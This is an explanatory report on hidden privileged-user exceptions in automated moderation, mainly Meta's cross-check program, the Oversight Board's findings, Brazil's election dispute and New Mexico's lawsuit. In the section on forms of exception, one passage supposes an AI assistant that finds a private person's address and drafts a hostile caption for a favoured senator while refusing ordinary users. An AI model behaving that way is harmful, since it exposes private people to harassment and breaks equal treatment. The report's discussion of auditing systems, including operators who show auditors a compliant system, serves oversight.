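# Hidden privileged-user exceptions in AI systems and how outsiders could detect them

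## What a privileged-user exception is and where it sits in an automated system

Platforms, public agencies and AI companies use automated systems to apply rules to very large numbers of people. Software takes down posts, suspends accounts, picks travellers to search and declines requests made to a chatbot. The operator normally publishes its rules, which are its stated policy, and says that they apply to everyone.

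The policy a system carries out can differ from the published one. *Security policy audits* (Narayanan and Lee, 2022) makes this distinction for privacy, where an outside audit can uncover a company's "actual, operative" policy and compare it with the expressed one. The gap often has a mundane cause. When Narayanan, Lee and their colleagues phoned American mobile carriers to test how staff checked a caller's identity, some staff forgot to check, with no intent to favour anyone.

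A privileged-user exception is a rule, list, score or trained behaviour that gives some users better treatment than the stated policy gives others in the same situation. For example, two accounts with the same record might post the same thing and get different results because of one user's fame, revenue or office. Many published rules take a user's history into account, so an account with nine recorded violations will fare worse than a clean one for the same post, but this is not an exception because the rule treats everyone with nine violations the same way. Exceptions are usually made with an allowlist (or whitelist), a list of accounts or people that the system exempts from a check or penalty.

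### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a platform forbids users to publish a private person's home address, and someone posts a neighbour's address with an angry caption. The steps below simplify the Oversight Board's account of Meta's system in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board based its account on the company's answers. Other operators arrange the steps differently, but most need something like each of them.

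The system first detects a possible violation when another user reports the post or a classifier (a program trained to sort permitted content from forbidden) scores it above some threshold. An operator could already favor certain accounts at this stage by setting a higher threshold for them or discounting reports against them. Later stages would hold no trace of this because the post never counted as a violation.

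Next, the system looks up the account before it acts. In 2022, Meta's system did this in two steps. It first checked for automatic exemptions from particular rules. If none applied, it determined whether the post should get further review under cross-check, the program through which Meta holds back enforcement on some posts.

Extra review then sends the post to human reviewers. The user's identity can determine whether anyone reviews it, how many people do, and which rules they may apply. Meta's written policies were the same for everyone, but only specialised teams could apply some rules and allowances, such as the one for newsworthy posts, and most users' posts never reached those teams. For that reason, the Oversight Board said Meta's repeated statement that the same policies apply to all users was misleading.

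If the finding stands, the system takes an enforcement action, such as removal or a warning screen, and may also penalise the account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta penalises accounts. Violations add up as strikes, which expire after a year. The first strike usually brings a warning, and after enough strikes Meta closes the account. Meta can also close an account for a single violation if it judges, case by case, that the violation is grave enough. An operator can favour some users by setting different strike thresholds for their accounts, and case-by-case judgement can favour someone even when there is no list of privileged users.

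The ranking stage processes every post, whether or not it breaks the rules, and determines how many people see it. Account identity can be one of hundreds of inputs. A favour at this stage need not involve a violation, so it leaves no enforcement record for anyone to inspect later.

### Five forms of exception

Suppose a senator with ten million followers posts the address. Under a full exemption, the post stays up permanently. Under delayed enforcement, the platform removes it after several days of review, by which time most of the people who will ever see it have seen it. Under lighter penalties, the platform removes the post as fast as it would remove anyone's but records no strike, so the senator can do the same next week without getting closer to a ban.

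Extra reach means that the ranking software places the senator's posts in more feeds than it would place the same posts from another account. This increases the harm a bad post does, but it also applies to posts that break no rule. Different model behaviour means that an AI system responds differently to the senator's requests than to the same requests from other users. The senator asks the platform's assistant to find the neighbour's address and draft the caption, and the assistant complies where it would refuse an ordinary user. The cause may be a written instruction that the operator gives the model. It may also lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in which case there is no list of privileged users to find.

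Each form of exception leaves evidence in a different place, so the form affects how outsiders can detect it. A visitor can notice a full exemption by checking whether the post is still there, but only someone who recorded the times can notice a delay. Strikes are kept in account records that the public cannot see, and differences in reach are visible at best in view counts. A model's favouritism can be detected only by giving it the same request under different identities.

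### Hidden exceptions, and unequal results without any exception

Some exceptions are public. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) reports that during Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2026, Meta told the court that staff would manually check any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Ordinary advertisers had no such promise, but anyone could learn that the arrangement existed, whom it covered and why, and could argue about it. An exception is hidden if the operator does not disclose at least one of its existence, criteria and beneficiaries to the people the policy governs. A platform that admits to having a list but keeps the names and entry criteria secret still has a hidden exception.

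The Brazilian dispute also shows why unequal results do not prove that an exception exists. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta replied that it "applies the same rules to all candidates, parties, and political viewpoints", according to ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026), but it conceded some of the incidents. For a time, its image generator blocked some users from making pictures of Lula while allowing pictures of Bolsonaro. Meta attributed this to a loophole involving first names and electoral numbers. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined the technical explanation. Their argument is fair but not conclusive, because a faulty filter can block one name and miss another without anyone intending it.

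Procedural regularity means that every decision came from the same announced procedure, whoever it concerned. It differs from equality of outcomes between groups, which means that the results do not fall harder on one group than on another. *Accountable algorithms* (2017), an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, treats discrimination as a further question, covered by the legal doctrines of disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) and disparate impact (a neutral rule that burdens one group more). Either property can hold without the other. A platform that applies the same classifier to every post may still wrongly remove far more posts in Tigrinya than in Portuguese if the classifier is less accurate in Tigrinya. A platform could also remove the same share of posts from two rival parties while quietly exempting each party's leader. Privileged-user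 exceptions are failures of procedural regularity, and comparing group averages is a poor way to find them.

### The case for exceptions

Automated moderation makes many mistakes because it handles so much content. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. The Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. Some of these are false positives, meaning enforcement against something that broke no rule. No company can assign a specialist to every mistake, so it has to set priorities, and defenders of exceptions say specialists should go where a mistake would be most serious.

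A small calculation makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is wrong, *L* the loss if the system wrongly removes the post, *r* the cost of a further review, and *H* the harm that a violating post does while it stays up waiting. If the review always reaches the right answer, holding back enforcement is worthwhile when

*pL* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*

For a head of state announcing an evacuation, *L* is very large. For a war reporter, *p* is high as well. A reporter who gives the street address of a shelled apartment block may trip the same classifier as the angry neighbour. Meta told the Board that it had mistakenly removed the work of journalists in conflict zones where groups it had designated as dangerous were active. It also cited members of marginalised communities who lost posts under the hate speech rules after re-sharing hate speech to condemn it.

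Timing can raise *L* too. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action on early voting (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). The same suspension would have mattered much less on another afternoon. Meta later said that its automated protections had acted wrongly.

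The idea also has support outside the companies. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Oversight Board that a user-based system of this kind was valuable and arguably necessary, provided Meta became far more transparent about it.

In the same inequality, *H* grows with the audience just as *L* does, so fame alone doesn't decide whether an exception is justified. Flags on a pop star's posts may be mistaken no more often than flags on anyone else's, and when the posts do break the rules, more people see them. The argument is good for people whose legitimate work looks like a violation, but much weaker for people who are merely important to the operator. Extra review also doesn't require a list of names, since an operator can choose posts by how likely and how harmful a mistake would be, regardless of who wrote them. The post doesn't have to stay up during that review either,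 and the Board recommended removing or hiding the most severe content in the meantime.

### The same mistakes without the remedy

Ordinary users are subject to the same error-prone systems, and many reports in 2026 described what happened to them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays several cases from the *New York Times*, including that of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not appeal again. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), drawing on the Canadian Press and CBC, describes how Jasmine Ault in Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes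 and never told her which rule the profile had broken. *Back in Business* (Boston 25 News) reported that the Massachusetts attorney general's office had confirmed a rise in complaints about lockouts, amid what users called false accusations of child sexual exploitation.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first case about a permanently disabled account, most of them from users who did not understand their own ban or thought it was wrong. Neither figure gives an error rate, because people who complain are a self-selected group and some of them will have broken the rules.

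Meta disputes that AI has made things worse. Its spokesman told the *Times* that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. Even if these claims are true, they concern the number of mistakes, whereas the objection to privileged exceptions concerns who can get a mistake corrected. When Meta (2026) announced its move to AI enforcement in March, it said people would keep "a key role" in appeals against account disablement. By June, according to *Financial Times* figures that Wallace cites, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

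Knowing someone did work in several of the cases. Hackers had seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. In the case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram account had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed those threats only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Meta also openly sells a privilege, the Meta Verified subscription with round-the-clock support, but commenters who had paid for it said they still could not get meaningful assistance.

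These points don't refute the inequality above, but they do raise doubts about how an operator estimates *L*. A lost livelihood is a large loss to the person but a very small one to the company, so a company that first protects the people who could embarrass it is measuring its own loss. If the most influential users rarely encounter the system's mistakes, the operator also has less incentive to fix them, because it hears less from the people best placed to make it do so.

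### What an outsider can see

How much of this a person can check depends on their access to the system. Users see only their own case, and often only part of it. A commenter on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* complained that Meta links to a section of its rules without identifying the post or message at fault, and that the appeal is a button with no room for a written answer. People who benefit from an exception may know no more. As of 2022, Meta did not tell users that they were on its cross-check lists. Neither group can tell whether an outcome came from an exception or from chance.

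Researchers can collect many cases and run their own experiments. They usually rely on black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its code, logs or weights. Narayanan and Lee describe a test done without the companies' cooperation, in which the team called five mobile carriers 50 times to try to hijack phone numbers the team had set up, and succeeded 39 times. They acknowledge that the work is slow (one study of password rules took 200 to 300 hours), that platforms have used legal and technical restrictions to obstruct researchers, and that a company can dismiss any finding as a one-off if there are no reliable numbers. Exceptions for privileged users are harder still to test, because researchers can open many accounts of their own but can't open one that belongs to a head of state.

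An auditor has inside access, on terms the operator has agreed to. With the decision logs, an auditor could try to re-run recorded decisions under the stated policy and check whether the results match, a method called reperformance. But the auditor depends on what the operator hands over. The Oversight Board repeatedly asked Meta for the list of accounts entitled to extra review. Meta cited privacy law and, after almost five months, supplied a version without names that gave details such as each account's type, its country and whether Meta counted it as a "partner". An operator acting in bad faith could go further and show the auditor a compliant system while running a different one for users, a practice known as fairwashing.

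Regulators and courts can compel companies to provide evidence. On 15 October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally, under threat of a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, it gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. According to Wallace, Meta answered with a list of 17 measures, and prosecutors told the court that the company had still not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. A list of measures describes what a company has undertaken to do. To establish whether Meta's systems had treated the two campaigns alike, the court would have needed records of what those systems did and someone able to interpret them.

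## Meta's cross-check program

More is public about cross-check than about most privileged-user exceptions, because a former employee copied internal documents and the Oversight Board then asked the company 74 questions. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, started the program in 2013. It publicly acknowledged cross-check years before the documents came out, but didn't disclose how many accounts the program covered or that posts from those accounts stayed up while awaiting review.

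### How it came to light

An early sign of the program came in July 2018, when British broadcaster Channel 4's *Dispatches investigation reveals how Facebook moderates content* described "Shielded Review", a practice that applied to popular pages. Bickert (2018), Facebook's head of global policy, replied in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe* that cross-check simply gave some content a second review and that "there are no special protections for any group". She wrote that the far-right group Britain First had been in the program and that Facebook had still removed its pages that March for repeated violations. Cross-check also covered the BBC, Channel 4 itself and an American civil rights activist. Facebook did not want to mistakenly delete the activist's posts about the hate speech he received.

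Early in 2021, Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts to the Oversight Board and asked how to penalise political leaders. According to the Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Facebook left cross-check out of the referral, although the Board came to believe that the program covered many such leaders. Facebook mentioned it only when the Board asked whether Trump's page had gone through ordinary moderation. Its answer matched Bickert's post and linked to it.

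In its decision that May, the Board asked Facebook to explain how it chose accounts for cross-check, and to report how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones. Facebook said it was carrying out the first request in full, but in its published explanation it referred to "high-visibility content" and gave no criteria for choosing accounts. It refused the second, saying it had no way to measure the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

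In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that the program included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The newspaper also quoted a confidential internal review from 2019, which found that favouritism towards these users was common and "not publicly defensible". Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* reproduces a passage in which the reviewers called the mismatch between the company's practice and its public statements "a breach of trust". Some of the favoured users could avoid any penalty by editing or deleting a violating post within 24 hours.

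Facebook disputed parts of this when it briefed the Board that month. The newspaper had reported that up to 90% of reports against cross-checked accounts went unreviewed. Facebook said this figure came from an analysis of anecdotal cases, and that moderators were now reviewing 84% of the flagged content from accounts in the program. It also denied "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting certain accounts from enforcement of its rules. But by Facebook's own figure, 16% of the flagged content got no review, and the Oversight Board pointed out that this content stayed up, which in effect put the users who posted it on a whitelist.

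The company conceded that the phrase "small number of decisions" could mislead. It averaged fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, which is small compared with millions of daily decisions. But a program that produces few decisions can still give millions of people an advantage whenever they need it. In October 2021, the Oversight Board's co-chairs wrote that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" and that leaving cross-check out of the Trump referral was "not acceptable". By then, Facebook had asked the Board for a formal opinion on the program. The Board delivered it in December 2022.

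The size of the lists is still uncertain. Meta's web page *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports about 660,000 users and other entities on 16 October 2021, about a ninth of the *Journal*'s number for the year before. Meta may have shortened the lists, or the two figures may count different things. Removing some accounts would make sense, since most employees could add one until September 2020, when the company restricted that power to a designated group.

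### What happened to a flagged post

The Oversight Board's opinion describes the system as Meta said it worked in 2022. After software or a reviewer flagged a post, Meta's system first checked for a "technical correction", the company's term for an automatic bar on enforcement. Each correction applied to one account and one kind of violation, and it blocked nearly every attempt to enforce the rule against that violation. Flags for other violations were processed as usual. The Board called this an allowlist, despite its limited scope.

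Meta told the Board that it applied about 1,000 technical corrections a day, mainly to override flags for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation, and that four were active on 21 September 2022. It did not disclose how many accounts benefited. In its reply to the Board's opinion, Meta gave the example of reputable publishers that post so often that they trigger the spam classifier. Letting their posts through seems sensible, and a human reviewer would add little.

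The danger is that separate corrections can add up to a broad exemption. Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that different teams had in the past applied different corrections to the same account, until some accounts escaped many kinds of enforcement. It called this the inadvertent result of a decentralised system. If so, a celebrity could end up above the rules without anyone deciding it, because several teams could each waive one rule. The admission also undercuts Facebook's 2021 denial, since these accounts fit the company's own definition of whitelisting. Meta has since dated the technical corrections system to early 2022, so the practice it described presumably belonged to an older arrangement.

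If no correction applied, the system checked whether the account was on a list. Meta called this part of cross-check Early Response Secondary Review (ERSR) and renamed it SSR in April 2024. One Meta page expands SSR as Secondary Sensitive Entity Review, another as Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. The lists covered government and civic figures, people involved in major world events, media organisations, businesses and creators. They also included accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, accounts that posed a legal risk, and some whose content was already under review.

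Businesses and creators could qualify by reaching a set amount of spending or revenue. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake, and the most sensitive tag corresponded to "escalation at the highest levels (CEO, COO)". A single employee could add an account to a list, and no one had to check the decision. Most entries expired after a year, but those for government and civic accounts had no default expiry.

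A post from a listed account could go through five reviews, counting the original flag as the first. A regional "Market Team" of employees and contractors who knew the country and its languages did the second. If they also found a violation, they passed the post to the Early Response Team, which was the first with the power to remove it and could also apply exceptions such as newsworthiness. That team had no regional or language expertise and relied on translations and the Market Team's notes. In difficult cases, it could bring in policy, communications and legal staff for a fourth review, and Meta's senior leadership could carry out a fifth.

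At every stage, if a single reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. This rule makes wrongful removals less likely but leaves more violating posts up. Suppose each reviewer independently misjudges one post in ten. After two further reviews, Meta would wrongly remove only 1% of the acceptable posts in the queue, because both reviewers would have to be wrong. But it would leave up 19% of the violating posts, because one wrong reviewer is enough. With four further reviews, that share rises to 34%. These numbers are not estimates of Meta's error rates, because real reviewers see each other's notes and the later ones have more context. They do show that the procedure favours listed users even if no reviewer intends to.

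Posts from accounts that were not on a list could get further review through General Secondary Review (GSR), which Meta introduced in 2021 and extended to all users in early 2022. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scored each flagged post by how sensitive the topic and account were, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag was to be wrong and how many people the post would probably reach. Posts with high scores joined a queue for human review. Topic and account sensitivity carried the most weight, and Meta based account sensitivity largely on its existing lists, so a user's importance to the company still counted in the part of cross-check that covered all users.

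The same Market Teams reviewed both queues and had to handle listed accounts first. A shortage of reviewers favoured listed users, because their posts stayed up until somebody reviewed them. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta carried out the original penalty.

According to the Board, people could see and share posts in both queues while the posts awaited review. Meta replied that it already removed some "extremely high severity" content before the extra review and made some other content less visible. It did not say when it had started doing this, and the Board had written that even high-severity posts by listed users stayed up until all the necessary reviews were complete. If a government asked Meta to remove a post, however, a specialised team could do so immediately, whether or not the account was on a list.

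### Delays and overturn rates

Meta wanted its Market Teams to finish their review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how severe the violation might be. The Oversight Board reported that, from March 2021 to February 2022, a final decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post spent 222 days in the queue. Meta said it had classed the posts with long waits as low in severity. It also told the Board that most views happen soon after content is posted, which means that a violating post had usually reached most of its audience before Meta ruled on it.

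Meta relied on the overturn rate to show that cross-check was worthwhile. This is the share of posts initially judged to violate its rules that a later review finds acceptable. For GSR, the rate was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. For listed users, Meta gave the Board several figures, ranging from 30% to 90% depending on the period.

An overturn rate of 30% means Meta ultimately found that 70% of the posts it was holding for listed users broke its rules. Meta said in late 2021 that it was handling several thousand cross-check reviews a day, with listed accounts in the minority. If, on that basis, 1,000 posts from listed accounts entered the queue each day, 700 of them would break the rules, and with an average wait of five days about 3,500 violating posts would be visible at any moment. With the American average of 12 days, there would be 8,400. With an overturn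 rate of 90% and a five-day wait, there would be 500. Violating posts may have waited longer than the average, because posts that the Market Team cleared left the queue early.

The overturn rate also lets us apply the inequality for holding back enforcement, *pL* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*, to Meta's figures. If reviewers judge correctly, the overturn rate equals *p*, the chance that a flag is wrong. If we ignore the cost of review, then at an overturn rate of 30%, a wrongful removal has to be at least 2.3 times as bad as leaving a violating post up to justify the wait. At 90%, a wrongful removal only has to be about a ninth as bad.

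For GSR posts, with overturn rates of 70% to 80%, the required ratio lies between 0.25 and 0.43. These posts consistently merited a second review but got one only if reviewers had time left over. Many of the posts that timed out were probably harmless, but Meta removed them anyway. Meta told the Board that it wanted a high overturn rate, because a low one would mean it was cross-checking "the wrong content". By that standard, its lists sometimes selected the wrong content.

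The program also disproportionately covered users in the United States and Canada. The two countries accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the accounts on the lists and 42% of the content reviewed through them. On average, a listed account there generated nearly three times as much reviewed content as one elsewhere. Favouritism may not explain all of this difference, since those accounts may post more or Meta may detect violations better in English. The Board pointed out that Meta's average revenue per person in the two countries was about three times what it was in Europe and 12 times what it was in the Asia-Pacific region.

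How Meta filled the lists is more direct evidence of its priorities. A dedicated team worked to enrol every eligible government official and organisation. Meta cited journalists and human rights defenders when it explained why cross-check was needed, but it had no comprehensive system for enrolling them and left the choice to scattered staff with local knowledge. The Board concluded that the program appeared to serve business concerns more directly than it served vulnerable voices.

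### The Neymar case

In 2019, after a woman had accused the Brazilian footballer Neymar of rape, he posted sexual images of her on Facebook and Instagram without her consent. Fortune (2022), citing the *Journal* and the *Guardian*, reported that moderators could not take the posts down immediately because of his cross-check status. The images stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views.

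Meta told the Oversight Board that a backlog caused the delay. The Board found it difficult to understand how such images, on an account with more than 100 million followers, had not reached the front of the queue if Meta had any system for prioritizing urgent cases. Meta may not have had one, since it says it began ordering most of the queue by risk only in 2020, the year after the incident.

A backlog can't explain why the penalty was so light. Meta would normally disable an account for posting such images. In this case it removed the content and imposed no other consequence, as it eventually disclosed when the Board asked. After that decision, Meta announced a deal under which Neymar would stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming. The timing is a reason to want the records of who made the decision, though it doesn't prove that commercial interest saved his account.

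Neymar's case combined delayed enforcement with a lighter penalty, and the delay was easier for outsiders to discover. Anyone looking at his page that day could see that the images were still up. People could also see afterwards that his account was still open, but they needed internal documents to learn that another user would have lost theirs. The Board could not tell how many similar cases there had been.

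### What the Board could not find out

Meta answered 58 of the Oversight Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partially and five not at all. Its refusal to hand over the list of protected accounts hindered the Board most. Meta provided a version without names, but for a quarter of the Instagram accounts on it, the Board learned only that they existed. Meta gave no country or language for these accounts and counted them as neither "civic" nor "partner". The Board therefore couldn't check whether dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

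The Board also asked whether listed users received lighter penalties. Meta said it did "not have statistically significant data" comparing penalties for cross-checked accounts with those for others, and that it knew of no research on the question. The Board was troubled that Meta had either chosen not to track this or failed to disclose it. Either way, an outside investigator can cite the Neymar penalty as one known instance but has no overall rate to compare it with.

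Meta likewise gave the Board no sign that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The overturn rate does not measure this, because it counts wrong reversals along with right ones. If a reviewer afraid of angering a senator clears a post that plainly breaks the rules, the overturn rate rises and the program looks more effective by Meta's measure. To separate corrected mistakes from favouritism, someone would have to judge a sample of the same posts again without knowing who wrote them.

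The Oversight Board found one close comparison in its own cases. Al Jazeera, whose page was under cross-check, posted a news item about a group that Meta classed as dangerous, and an exception for news reporting covered the post. An ordinary user shared the same post and Facebook removed it, although the rules contained a similar exception for neutral discussion. This is nearly a paired test, in which the same case goes through the system under two identities, but a news organisation and a person sharing its work are not in quite the same situation. The Board took it as evidence that different procedures can produce different results even when the written rules are the same.

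The Oversight Board could not learn from its casework how often this happened. In late spring 2022, users could not appeal to the Board over about 35% of cross-checked content. Facebook also added users to cross-check when the Board selected their appeals, so their later treatment was little guide to how Facebook treated ordinary users.

### The recommendations and Meta's answers

The Board made 32 recommendations. In early 2023, Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five, and said it would assess whether the remaining one was feasible. The table shows Meta's responses that matter most for detecting unequal treatment.

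| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer | Meta's reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for getting on a list | In part: it would publish categories but not detailed criteria | Detailed criteria would make manipulation easier, and they change often |
| Let users apply for a place | Declined | Bad actors would exploit the process |
| Publicly mark the accounts of state actors, candidates, business partners and media | Declined | Attackers would target the accounts, and some users might post more harmful content |
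| Hide or remove potentially severe violations during review | In full | It said it already did this for some extremely severe content |
| Take repeat violators off the lists | In part: violations would bring an audit forward | Past violations don't rule out a serious mistake later |
| Publish the views that violating posts gain while awaiting review | Declined | It already reported how common violating content was overall |
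| Set clear criteria for technical corrections and publish the number of accounts | In full | It would keep working to exclude very severe violations |

Meta has better reason to keep some criteria secret than others. If it announced that a certain number of followers earned a place on the list, people would buy followers. A threshold based on advertising revenue is harder to cheat, because an advertiser would have to spend the money. Keeping that criterion secret mostly spares Meta from having to defend it.

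The Board had already considered the objection to marking accounts. It accepted that hackers might want to seize a protected account and that some users might face harassment. It answered that Meta could give these accounts better security and leave human rights defenders and other people at risk unmarked unless they chose otherwise. Many people already assume that famous accounts are in the program, so an attacker would learn little from a mark on a president's page. Meta also worried that publicity about a user's status could lead to more harmful content. This is hard to reconcile with its assurances that cross-check protects nobody from the rules, because users without such protection would have no reason to behave worse on learning of their status.

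Meta replied that listed accounts that repeatedly break its rules accumulate strikes like any others and lose access when they reach the limit. It added that reaching the limit "will itself prompt a cross-check review". A listed user's penalty therefore goes through the same protective procedure as the user's posts.

Meta also kept most of the staffing arrangements the Board had objected to. The Board wanted at least two people from different teams to approve each addition to a list, but Meta said this would take staff away from urgent work. The Board also wanted Meta to keep the human rights side of cross-check separate from business considerations and from its public policy staff, some of whom lobby governments. Meta agreed to separate the two kinds of account where possible, but said business considerations would always be part of its operations and that it would keep consulting the public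 policy team.

Meta used the label "implementing fully" for commitments of very different strength. When the Board recommended a way for outside researchers to get non-public data on cross-check, Meta applied this label and promised to "evaluate possible solutions". It had used the same label in 2021 for the explanation that contained no criteria. It made a firmer promise to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It also said it would explore letting these accounts' posts time out when volumes surged, as GSR posts did, with the previous decision taking effect. Timeouts would matter more than most of the other changes, because listed users would no longer gain from a shortage of reviewers.

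The refusal to publish view counts is the most serious for outsiders trying to judge the program. They can use delays and overturn rates to estimate how many violating posts are up at a given time, but not how many people see them. A single post by someone like Neymar can get more views than thousands of others combined. Meta's overall figure for violating content covers every user, so outsiders can't use it to isolate the contribution of listed accounts.

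### Cross-check in 2025 and 2026

Meta kept the program after the criticism. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the teams responsible for cross-check asked the Board in March 2025 how they could extend it to more users and make it more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* still referred to the "ongoing implementation" of the 2022 opinion. Meta's public description of cross-check, last updated in November 2024, was still on its website in June 2026 and described both the lists and GSR as current practice.

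On that page, Meta says that it audits the lists every year and that only designated staff can add accounts. It names the broad categories of people it includes, among them advertisers "of high value", whom it protects partly for revenue. Users can request removal through a form, but Meta will not confirm whether they were on the list or whether it has removed them. The exception and its rough criteria are therefore public, but it is still a hidden exception because Meta does not reveal who benefits, even to the users themselves.

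The same page describes another safeguard, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case back to reviewers until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. Meta reported in 2025 that the Board had advised the company's product teams on how to use this system better. Unlike cross-check, a majority vote has no built-in bias toward one outcome. If three reviewers each independently misjudge one post in ten, the majority will err about 3% of the time, whether or not the post breaks the rules.

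It is harder to say how much cross-check has improved in practice. The public description contains no delay or overturn figures. Its only count of listed accounts is from October 2021, and it still refers to the end of 2021 as a future date. The Board's numbers from 2022 therefore describe only how the program worked then. Later evidence about the size of the list came from New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the state challenged the company's claim that it enforces its rules equally.

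## New Mexico's case against Meta over equal enforcement

New Mexico sued Meta under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law that penalises businesses for misleading the public, so it did not have to show that Facebook owed its users equal treatment. Similarly, a bank may be free to let its richest depositors skip the queue, but it gets into trouble if it advertises that every customer waits in the same queue and some people choose the bank for that reason. A hidden exception can likewise become unlawful deception when a company's conduct differs from its public promise and the law penalises that difference.

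Hector Balderas, then the state's attorney general, filed the suit in 2021. His successor, Raúl Torrez, took it to trial in Santa Fe in September 2026. The suit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. Most news coverage therefore treated it as a privacy case, but the state also challenged what Facebook had said about enforcing its rules. *New Mexico Department of Justice presents Mark Zuckerberg deposition* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's lawyer, Randi McGinn, questioned Zuckerberg for nearly an hour before turning to the data breach. She spent much of the deposition on content moderation and misinformation.

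New Mexico also won a separate case against Meta in 2026, over child safety. According to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that case had a jury trial from February to March and a trial before a judge alone in May. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and the judge added $567 million in August. Those sums are separate from the $25 billion penalty in the Facebook case.

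### The state's argument

The state began with Facebook's public statements, putting 29 by the company and its leaders before the jury. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) quotes one well-known privacy promise, which Mark Zuckerberg made in 2010: "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." On enforcement, McGinn confronted Zuckerberg with a promise to treat politicians the same as ordinary users. The state also pointed to public declarations that content violating the rules must be removed without exception.

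The state then compared these promises with Facebook's practice, citing cross-check and an allowlist that McGinn said shielded politicians from fact-checks. A cross-checked post has been flagged, so there is a record of the flag, the wait and the final decision. But if a politician is exempt from fact-checking, nobody checks the claim, and there may be no record from which to work out what a fact-checker would have found.

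The state also had to show that Meta acted wilfully, because the Act's civil penalty of up to $5,000 applies to wilful violations. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook kept making its promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. Facebook's confidential 2019 review was a warning of this kind.

Finally, the state argued that the law allowed a penalty for each time someone in New Mexico may have seen a misleading statement, so a single sentence from Zuckerberg could count as more than a million violations. This step made the case worth billions of dollars, and it is also the step most open to challenge on appeal.

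### Zuckerberg's answers

On 10 September, McGinn's team played the jury a video deposition of Zuckerberg, which *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) describes. It lasts an hour and 37 minutes, and a timestamp suggests that the lawyers recorded it on 14 July. Zuckerberg maintained that Facebook's rules were the same for everyone. He said he had not seen the cross-check list, didn't know many of the details, and wasn't sure whether Meta had adopted the changes the Oversight Board recommended in 2022. When McGinn asked about the allowlist for politicians, he said he wasn't familiar with such a list.

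A lawyer's question is not evidence, and Zuckerberg's answer neither confirms nor refutes that the allowlist existed. Even if it did, the state's claim depends on when the allowlist was in use and when Facebook disclosed it. An undisclosed exemption could contradict every promise of equal treatment made while it was in force, but an exemption Facebook had already announced could not make a later, accurate statement misleading.

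His ignorance of the details helps him personally, since someone who has never seen a list is less likely to have lied about it, but it is worse for the company, because he was vouching for equal enforcement without having checked. His uncertainty about the Board's recommendations is also odd, given that Meta had published its answer to each of them in early 2023, but it doesn't show that Meta failed to make the changes. The staff who run cross-check would be much better witnesses on whether it did.

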